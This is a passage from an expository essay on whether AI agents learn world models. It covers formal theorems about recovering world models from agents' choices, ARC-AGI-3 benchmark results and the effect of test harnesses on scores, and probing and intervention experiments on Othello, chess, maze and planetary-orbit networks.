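The switching point is less certain if the cart is imperfect. With a failure rate of 0.5, the cart can take the worse bet whenever that bet has at least half the better one's chance of winning. When k is 8, it has to press left, because 0.26 is less than half of 0.74. When k is 9, it can press either button, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. The cart may therefore switch at 9 or 10, so the examiner's estimate will be 0.9 or 1.0.

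Richens and colleagues also state that for small failure rates and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n. Their appendix supports this with some conditions. The derivation replaces the count of successes with a normal curve, which works only if the examiner can expect many successes and many failures. If m is the number of attempts, the error is then at most about

δ · √( πP(1 − P) / 8m ) + (1/m) · (1/2 + √(2π)/2).

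The appendix gives the last constant as √(2π), but the line before it implies half that value. Correcting this doesn't change how the error scales. With 500 attempts at a probability of 0.5 and no failures, the appendix's result gives an error of about 0.004, compared with 0.02 from the general bound. The result doesn't help with the transition with probability 0.01 at depth 101, because an examiner would expect an average of only 0.5 successes in 50 attempts.

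For each transition, the proof requires the agent to be good only at the either-or goals with different values of k, not at every possible goal. These are still odd goals that nobody would normally train a robot on. A person can state one in a sentence, but a list of the acceptable sequences for the version with 50 attempts would have 2⁵⁰ entries, about a million billion.

### Agents that look one step ahead

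The theorem gives no useful information about agents that handle only goals with a depth of one. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second result for agents whose goals all concern the next state. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices reveal no limits on any transition probability.

Suppose both of the cart's buttons do the same thing. Either press is optimal for the goal "be in room 3 after the next move", whether the chance of getting there is 0.9 or 0.1, so the examiner cannot learn that chance from which button the cart presses. More generally, a short-sighted agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

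Richens and colleagues present their main theorem partly as a reply to Brooks's case against world models. Their second result is compatible with robots like his. A robot that only has to avoid the chair in front of it doesn't meet the conditions under which an agent must have a world model. The searchless chess transformer doesn't meet them either, because it has only one goal.

### Extracting a model in practice

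To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random moves, with ten agents for each amount of training. Then they queried the agents with a simpler kind of either-or goal, whose two options are a run of successes and a run of failures.

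The cart has about a 0.5 per cent chance of 50 successes in a row, a 1 per cent chance of two slips in a row, and a 0.1 per cent chance of three. A perfect cart therefore prefers two slips to 50 successes, but 50 successes to three slips. This change of preference gives an estimate of about 0.89 for its chance of success on each attempt.

The average errors in the extracted probabilities were:

| Random moves in training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
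|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Testing an agent on deeper goals shows its model of the environment in finer detail, up to a point. The error that remains after that is presumably in the agent's own model. The agents trained on 500 moves had an inaccurate model of the environment, so further testing could not recover a better one.

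Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method worked anyway, because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for applying it to real systems, which tend to be good at some things and very bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same problem in theory by giving each transition its own set of goals. An agent's competence at those goals supports a claim about that transition alone. A delivery robot that is reliable in the north of a town could then be certified as knowing the northern streets, however badly it does in the south.

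However, the agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning that each had learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The extraction procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to exist, but not how accurate a world model an agent would learn from ordinary model-free training.

### Agents that randomise, or can't see

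Real agents often randomise and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

An agent that randomises doesn't commit to one bet, so the examiner looks at which first press is more likely. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can achieve a rate of one half or less by tossing a fair coin between the two bets. Exactly one bet would succeed, so the agent succeeds half the time, and no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time. The bound is also looser for a randomising agent. With 50 attempts at a probability of 0.5 and no failures, it is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. With a failure rate of 0.4, the two bounds are 0.18 and 0.09.

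The theorem still holds under partial observation, as when the cart is blindfolded and can't tell one room from another. A cart that does well enough at the either-or goals must still encode the chance of getting from room 2 to room 3. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, and explains that only the cart's first press has to use the information it encodes. After that it can push buttons at random, because the goals don't limit how long it may take. Sooner or later it will have pressed right in room 2 ten times, without ever detecting that it was there.

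Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false, and that it no longer holds in general if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of where it really is. Most practical goals for a robot with a camera have a deadline, and its designers can usually check success only through sensors. So the extension seems to establish less about ordinary agents that observe only part of their environment than it first appears to.

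Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two acceptable sequences, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. The theorem therefore requires far less of the agent, which no longer has to handle a million billion alternatives. For an agent that doesn't randomise and has a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. But with the constants in the proof for a perfect agent, and a probability of 0.5, the new bound is tighter only after about 700 attempts.

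### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem supports the claim that someone can recover information about the environment from the system, but not that the system has a separate part for that information. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

An enormous look-up table could satisfy the theorem if it had an entry for each goal, situation and stage of progress. The driver's table of turns is a small example. Anyone could work out the street map by asking her for directions from each junction to the next, but she still had to change nine entries when one street closed.

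A system can plan without ever storing an overall world model in one place. Suppose a program starts with a rough plan and draws a batch of possible world models at random. It scores each model by how well it fits the data and adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work in the better-fitting ones. Then it discards the batch and draws another. Under suitable conditions, the program ends up with the same plan as one that first formed an overall model and then planned with it, even though its memory never contains such a model. The method generally takes more computation, and it is not known whether the most efficient planners have to keep modelling and planning separate.

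Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring what an agent wants, works out the goal from a world model and a policy. With their theorem, Richens and colleagues complete the pattern by working out the world model from a policy and its goals. An observer has to see an agent act in several environments to identify its goal completely, and has to see it pursue several goals to identify the environment.

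Savage's theorem derives an agent's beliefs from its choices, but the agent can be coherent and wrong about everything. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. If an examiner assumes instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible given its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. Under either assumption, an agent with an excellent world model but a poor planner may fail so many goals that the procedure misses what it knows, though a probe of its activations might still find that knowledge.

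The theorem covers new goals in a fixed environment, not changes to the environment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that agents that cope with many such changes must have learned causes as well as probabilities. Suppose a warning light and a locked gate always appear together. A robot needs to know only this pattern to plan trips in the town as it is. If someone disconnects the light, the robot also needs to know whether the light caused the gate to lock.

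### The good regulator theorem

People sometimes cite a much older paper for the same conclusion, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat.

As Richens and colleagues explain, Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count that policy as a model of the system because it assigns an action to each state.

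That is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose an open overflow valve keeps the water in a tank at a constant level, however much flows in. The best regulator leaves the valve open all the time. Its policy is deterministic, so it counts as a model, but it responds the same way to a trickle and a flood, and nobody could use it to predict either. By contrast, an examiner can use an agent that satisfies the newer theorem to calculate what each action is likely to do.

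### Changing the goal or blocking a route

Researchers test large language models much as the experiments tested rats and people, by changing one thing about a familiar environment and seeing whether the model adapts immediately. They use this approach because they can't test a model on every relevant either-or goal, and its environment isn't a finite set of states.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues published an early example for language models, CogEval, in 2023. They described small environments in words, such as connected rooms with a reward in one of them, and based their questions on latent learning and similar experiments. Some questions involved a change to the environment, such as a moved reward, a blocked route or a new shortcut. The eight models they tested, including GPT-4, handled some of the simpler layouts, but they also invented connections that didn't exist and went round in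 loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no general ability to plan.

The conclusion applies to models that are now several generations old. The design also has a limit that matters more than the scores, because the description of the rooms gives the model its world model. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model can plan with information in front of it. When the language model that gave good directions for Manhattan failed after street closures, the fault could have been in what it had learned about the streets. A CogEval model that failed could have misread the description or searched it badly, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which.

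### Hiding the rules

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 goes further and gives the system neither the rules nor the goal. The foundation designed it after deciding that its two earlier sets of puzzles, in which the system had to find the rule connecting a few pairs of coloured grids, no longer measured what they were meant to. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the benchmark, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while working on one of these earlier puzzles. Those are the right codes for the puzzles, but the prompt hadn't mentioned any codes. The model had evidently seen a lot of similar material in training, so a correct answer was weaker evidence that it had worked out a new rule.

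Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. It has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. The game contains no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning, then work out how to win.

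The designers tried to rule out easier ways of succeeding. A program pressing buttons at random for a million steps was not supposed to get past any level after the tutorial. The designers also compared games by writing programs to solve them. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of separate programs for each.

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who completed the same level, not on how long it thinks. A system that tries everything will therefore score badly even if it wins, while one that works out the rules in a few actions will score well. This makes the benchmark a better test of learning a world model than a count of wins would be. The score isn't easy to compare with an ordinary person's, though. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling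 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

*ARC-AGI-3* reported that every leading AI system scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. The best score was 0.50 per cent after the foundation recalculated it in April. The paper argued that reasoning models were still tied to subjects covered in their training and showed limited ability in new ones. That description was soon out of date. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent under conditions suited to OpenAI's models.

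ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's play with that of about 500 members of the public. In a run under the second set of conditions, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that leading systems tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won. The finding suggests that learning how a game worked and what it rewarded was harder than acting on that knowledge.

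### Two harnesses, one network

The two sets of conditions differ in the *harness*, the software that shows the model each frame, carries out the model's action and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

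OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. The harness then in use discarded the model's reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

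OpenAI presented this as a better result than Claude Opus 5's, but the two models had played different sets of games under different conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that its standard settings exist to make comparisons fair. In September, many people made the same mistake on a larger scale when they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness, and that TNW's own coverage had made the comparison. On standard harnesses, the rise is still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

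ARC Prize tested Astra at each of its settings for how much reasoning to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The network's weights were the same throughout, but the system kept different amounts of what it had found out during play. The difference of 36 points at maximum effort therefore can't come from anything training stored in the weights.

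That makes sense for a game the system hasn't seen before. Its weights may contain a lot about games in general and how to explore them, but not the rules of this one. It has to work those out as it plays, then either keep them in its notes or hidden reasoning, or infer them again each time from the record of moves. If the harness deletes that material, the system loses part of its world model, and perhaps also the plan it was following. The scores don't show how much each loss lowered performance.

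The published figures don't show which of the Provider Adapter's two features matters more, because they cover only the two together. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent. If that setting really stops the hidden reasoning, saving that reasoning can't be what helped, and the benefit must come mainly from how the adapter handles the rest of the record.

So ARC-AGI-3 measures the skill of the network and its record together. A low score may mean that the system can't learn a world model, or only that the harness doesn't let it keep one. Anyone who looks for a new game's world model inside the network also has to examine the activations while the network has the record as input. The Provider Adapter makes this harder for outsiders, because it preserves hidden reasoning that ARC Prize can't read.

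### Models written down

The Standard harness is useful here because its notes are visible. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game. One line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Another listed, in order, the changes to make to two coloured mechanisms. Astra also noted which cell to click to operate each control. It often recorded facts about the game and plans for winning it in separate entries.

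Astra went further in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The patrol program is an explicit world model, which someone could in principle correct without changing the agent's destination. Astra's network and tools achieved this together, and the people in the comparison group had no such tools.

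Other developers have built systems that separate prediction from steering. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists DreamTeam, a system of six cooperating agents that write a runnable world model of each game and revise it as they play. In May 2026 its score on the public games was 38.1 per cent, at a cost of $18,000. The same page lists a score of 5.2 per cent for a system that has memory and can run code but lacks this design. The two systems may differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what the world model contributed.

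A system's written notes don't prove how it chooses its actions, because it might record a rule correctly and then act on something else. To test whether it uses the notes, an experimenter would have to change a line, such as the position of a wall, and see whether the system's next moves change to match.

### One goal per game

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in many environments with one hidden objective each, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires many goals in one environment. A system could therefore do very well on the benchmark with knowledge that is useful only for winning. It can't just replay a solution, because later levels require it to reuse earlier rules in new layouts. But no level requires it to use what it has learned about a game for a different purpose.

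The games are also deterministic, as ARC Prize notes, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player has to learn what each action does but never has to estimate how likely a result is. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well a system copes with open-ended goals, and the foundation doesn't claim that Astra's score makes it a general intelligence.

Testers could check reuse more directly by adding a new task after a system finishes a game, with the same rules but a different goal, such as getting a particular block into a corner or losing as quickly as possible. A system that has learned how the game works should need little or no further exploration, while one that has learned only how to win would have to experiment again. The number of extra actions would measure how much of its knowledge depended on the original goal.

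## Testing for a world model inside a network

Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for a world model directly, but they risk always finding one. A large network computes so many numbers that some combination of them will match almost any fact about the environment, whether or not the network uses it. The search therefore needs a definition of a world model and some controls.

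### A definition that can fail

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?*, propose a definition that experiments can check. Suppose the cart's wheels don't slip, and a network sees only the record of which buttons the cart has pressed. Let w be the real situation in the corridor, α(w) the record of presses, and f₁ the network's first few layers, which turn the record into activations. Let φ(w) be the fact of interest, in this case the number of the room. The activations contain a world model of the room if there is a probe g such that, at least approximately,

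g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In other words, reading the activations gives the same answer as looking in the corridor. Both g and φ must be simple in a sense the researcher chooses in advance. Usually g is linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the activations. Without this limit, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because a powerful enough probe could count the rooms itself from the record of presses.

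Three more conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can recover the same fact from the input. A network that receives a planet's positions will probably have its velocity somewhere in its activations, but velocity is little more than the difference between the last two positions. The world model is *emergent* if no simple function can recover the fact from the output, which excludes a network trained to name the room, since it has to represent the room to do so. The world model is *causal* if changing it changes the output to match the new state.

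In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a neuron that illustrates the last condition. Their network predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, and the neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive reviews when they fixed the neuron's value at one and negative reviews when they fixed it at zero. The neuron is a causal world model of the reviewer's mood, though it doesn't determine which character comes next.

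The definition covers only the present state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to later work, although a planner needs to model those effects.

### The procedure

The definition leads to a series of tests, each of which rules out a different mistake.

| Step | What a pass rules out | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say which states and transitions would count | Choosing a pattern after seeing the results | Everything else |
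| 2. Train a simple probe and test it on new examples | The activations lack the information | The input already contained it in a simple form, or the probe worked it out |
| 3. Train the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input | The input or the probe explains the result | The network never uses the information |
| 4. Change what the probe found and see whether the output fits the changed state | The information sits idle | The network also relies on other mechanisms |
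| 5. Repeat the tests on unfamiliar cases | The result depends on familiar patterns | The network wouldn't use the information for a new task |

An untrained network is a useful comparison because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can often recover a good deal of information from the network's activations. A failed test does not rule out a world model, since the information may be stored in a form the probe cannot read, or later layers may have undone the intervention.

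### Othello

The best-known example comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a network called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only the list of squares where players had placed discs, and had to predict a legal next move. To represent the colours on the board, it would have to work out every capture.

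Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was 0.02 per cent.

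The probes had to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their 27 per cent error rate on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. They were wrong about 25 per cent of the time on the untrained network, so the probe alone can't explain the low error.

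In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. The network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine the label with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a linear probe that identified all of them and was right about the colour of half the discs would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes scored 75 per cent for black and white, and 99.6 per cent for "mine" and "yours".

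Both teams then changed the board state encoded in the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. Nanda and colleagues added their probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". In each test, the researchers compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the changed board, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out.

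| Change to the board | Average errors without the intervention | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, board that can arise in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, board that can't arise in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is the most impressive, because the network could not have learned from any legal game which moves are legal on those boards. The interventions worked only when the researchers changed several layers, since later layers could otherwise recover the old board from activations the researchers hadn't changed.

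The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that doesn't rely on labelled examples.

However, the network can also find legal moves without the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, knowing what surrounds each one may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions this late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods.

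### A board built from local rules

A network can represent the board without computing it in a way that resembles the rules of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that Othello-GPT works out the board from many separate heuristics, each about a small area. One is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This heuristic is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the error.

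The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. The report identifies 610 neurons that each respond almost perfectly to a small group of these patterns. Neurons in three of the middle layers cover about 75 per cent of the patterns, or about 91 per cent if the standard is slightly looser. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, so no single neuron has much effect.

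The report's findings can't rule out that the network also uses a compact algorithm, though several readers doubted that one was possible. A simple program would update the board after each move, which can take up to 60 consecutive steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the finished board it computed for the previous move, because that board appears in layers too late to use. Any program that does all its checks at once would look like a collection of local rules.

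That seems right, and the interventions still show that the network uses the board, however it computes it. But the local rules may make the network harder to correct. If a new version of Othello abolished diagonal captures, a programmer would delete one part of an ordinary program. In Othello-GPT, she would probably have to find and change hundreds of neurons, much as the driver with the table had to change nine turns for one closed street.

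### Chess and mazes

Experiments with real chess games gave a similar result. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) showed that, with a suitable notation, simple prompts can test how well a model tracks the board. For example, if the notation gives a piece's starting square before its destination, a researcher can supply the starting square and check whether the model completes a legal move. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen used linear probes to find a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict the next character in game records. Editing that representation changed the network's behaviour.

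Karvonen also found an estimate of the players' skill inside the network, which helps it predict their moves, since weak players make weak moves. When he added a direction for high skill to the activations, the network won up to 2.6 times as often. It evidently had chess ability that it had not been using, because it was trained to predict the players' moves rather than to win.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a list of the open connections between neighbouring cells in a maze, a start and a target, and the networks had to produce the whole route. The researchers studied two networks of about 19 million parameters, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6 per cent of mazes and Terry solved 94.3 per cent.

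The team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. This meant they didn't have to decide in advance what form the information would take. Terry represented each connection with a single feature. Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. This may be why earlier attempts to edit such networks with a linear probe had failed.

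Spies and colleagues then switched connections on or off in the activations and checked whether the model's route fit the altered maze. Switching a connection on generally worked better than switching one off. In Stan, adding a connection worked 35 per cent of the time. Removing one never worked, but only because the test mazes had more connections than the mazes Stan was trained on, and Stan couldn't solve them even before the intervention. Because Stan could sometimes use an extra connection added directly to its activations, its trouble with longer lists seems to lie partly in reading them rather than in using the information in them.

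The maze results pass the intervention step, at least in part, but they are weaker evidence at the third step. The prompt lists every connection in the maze, so representing the connections takes much less work than reconstructing an Othello board from a list of moves.

### The inductive-bias probe

A network may contain a world model and still not rely on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with what they call an *inductive-bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some explanations over others when the data fit many of them. In its simplest form, the test has five steps:

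1. Say which state each input leads to.
2. Make up a task by giving each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
3. Train a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task.
4. Record the labels it gives to other inputs.
5. Repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compare the results.

For example, a cart that starts in room 1 ends up in room 2 after "right" and also after "right, right, left". A network that relies on the room should label these two records alike in each task. About half the time, it should give different labels to a record that ends in room 2 and one that ends in room 3, since half of the tasks label those rooms differently.

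The first score measures how consistently the network treats inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and the second measures how well it tells different states apart. Both run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. Neither is enough alone. For example, a network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

Vafa and colleagues tried the test on a corridor of five positions, almost the same as the cart's, and on Othello. They compared networks that had learned to predict moves with identical networks that had no earlier training. These are the results for three of the five designs they tested:

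| Network | Corridor: same room | Corridor: different rooms | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
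| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

An LSTM reads its input one item at a time and updates a running summary, and Mamba-2 works in a broadly similar way. Every trained network almost always predicted legal moves. But training on Othello left the transformer's first score about the same and made its second worse. In the corridor, scores fell as the number of rooms increased from two to five.

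The networks tended to confuse states that permitted the same next moves. In the corridor, rooms 2, 3 and 4 all allow the cart to go either way, so a network that only has to name a legal button can treat them as one room for that step. In Othello, the transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the resulting board still had the correct legal moves.

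This is compatible with the evidence from probes and interventions, because a network can store both the board and the order of the moves, and either could guide its predictions in a new task. The scores also depend on settings such as the number of examples per task. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for the same board and 0.36 for different boards. With 500, it scored 0.58 for the same board and 0.85 for different boards.

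Earlier training also helped a great deal when the new task was natural. The transformer trained to predict moves identified which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. It had clearly learned something reusable about the board, even if it didn't use the exact board position when the labels were arbitrary.

### Orbits without Newton's law

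The same team's most striking experiment concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can also be used to solve many problems that Kepler's ellipses can't.

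Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted new orbits extremely well. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps, than the error from predicting that the planet would stay where it was.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave a simple method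 the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair because Newton's formula requires the planet's mass, which the network couldn't have learned from the planet's positions. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass. The researchers allowed for the missing mass by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal the masses, but the formula they recovered was still wrong.

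Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested on a small version of the task. Each was given the positions of a planet and 10 of 450 force values, with no hint that the values were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. All three models date from 2025, and the test used only five solar systems, which is too few to establish much about language models in general.

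*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) suggests that the failure depends partly on how much of the past the network can see. In Newton's physics, a planet's next position follows from its last two and the acceleration a that gravity causes:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path. When the researchers gave a transformer only a few recent positions, it learned to predict this way. When they gave it a long record, it instead fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and extended the curve, as Kepler might have done.

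So prediction can lead to Newton's law if the training conditions favour it. A network without Newton's law may also still have a world model, but a different one from the one the researcher was testing for. An ellipse models the path of an undisturbed planet very well, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a rocket pushed the planet, which is the kind of prediction that planning requires.

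### Where things are and where they would go

Most positive results from probes concern the present state. A probe that finds the cart in room 2 doesn't establish that the network represents where either button leads. Othello-GPT computes each board from the whole list of moves, so it can track the board very accurately without computing how a move changes one board into the next. It has to encode some of the rules to identify legal moves, but it doesn't have to compute the board that each move would produce.

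Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the network's activations for the discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted it for one of those discs, the network's errors on the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. However, this direction represents a change that has already happened, not what a different move would do.

The maze networks come closer, because a connection between two cells shows where a move can lead. Spies and colleagues altered a transition by adding a connection, and the network changed its route to use it. But the prompt had supplied the transitions, so the experiment is better evidence that the network can use a world model than that it can learn one.

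To look for learned transitions, a researcher could train a probe to read from the network which room the cart would reach by pressing each button, including the one it doesn't press. She would need to leave some combinations of room and button out of the training, and to train a second probe of the same kind on the true room number and the button. If the second probe did just as well, the first might have learned the corridor's layout from its own training examples, and its success would be no evidence about the network.

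She could then change the activations to encode that pressing right in room 2 leads to room 4. The network's forecast for that button should change, while its record of the present room and its forecasts for the other buttons stay the same. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report evidence that the chess network Leela represents future moves. Such evidence goes beyond the present state, but it raises the question of how the network uses those moves to choose what to play.

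## Testing for planning inside a network

A network can represent a future move without planning it. If the cart always presses right, a probe will predict its next four presses perfectly, although the cart never computes where they lead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read the later numbers from the model's activations, but writing them takes no planning. To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to change its representation of the future and see what else changes.

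### Two causal conditions

Hanna and Ameisen say that a language model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of some later word or idea that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea, and not merely as the very next word.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

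Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not meet the second.

The cart would meet both conditions if the charger's room were locked, the key were in room 1, and a representation of unlocking the door made the cart fetch the key first. Deleting that representation would then stop the cart from going to room 1 and from unlocking the door.

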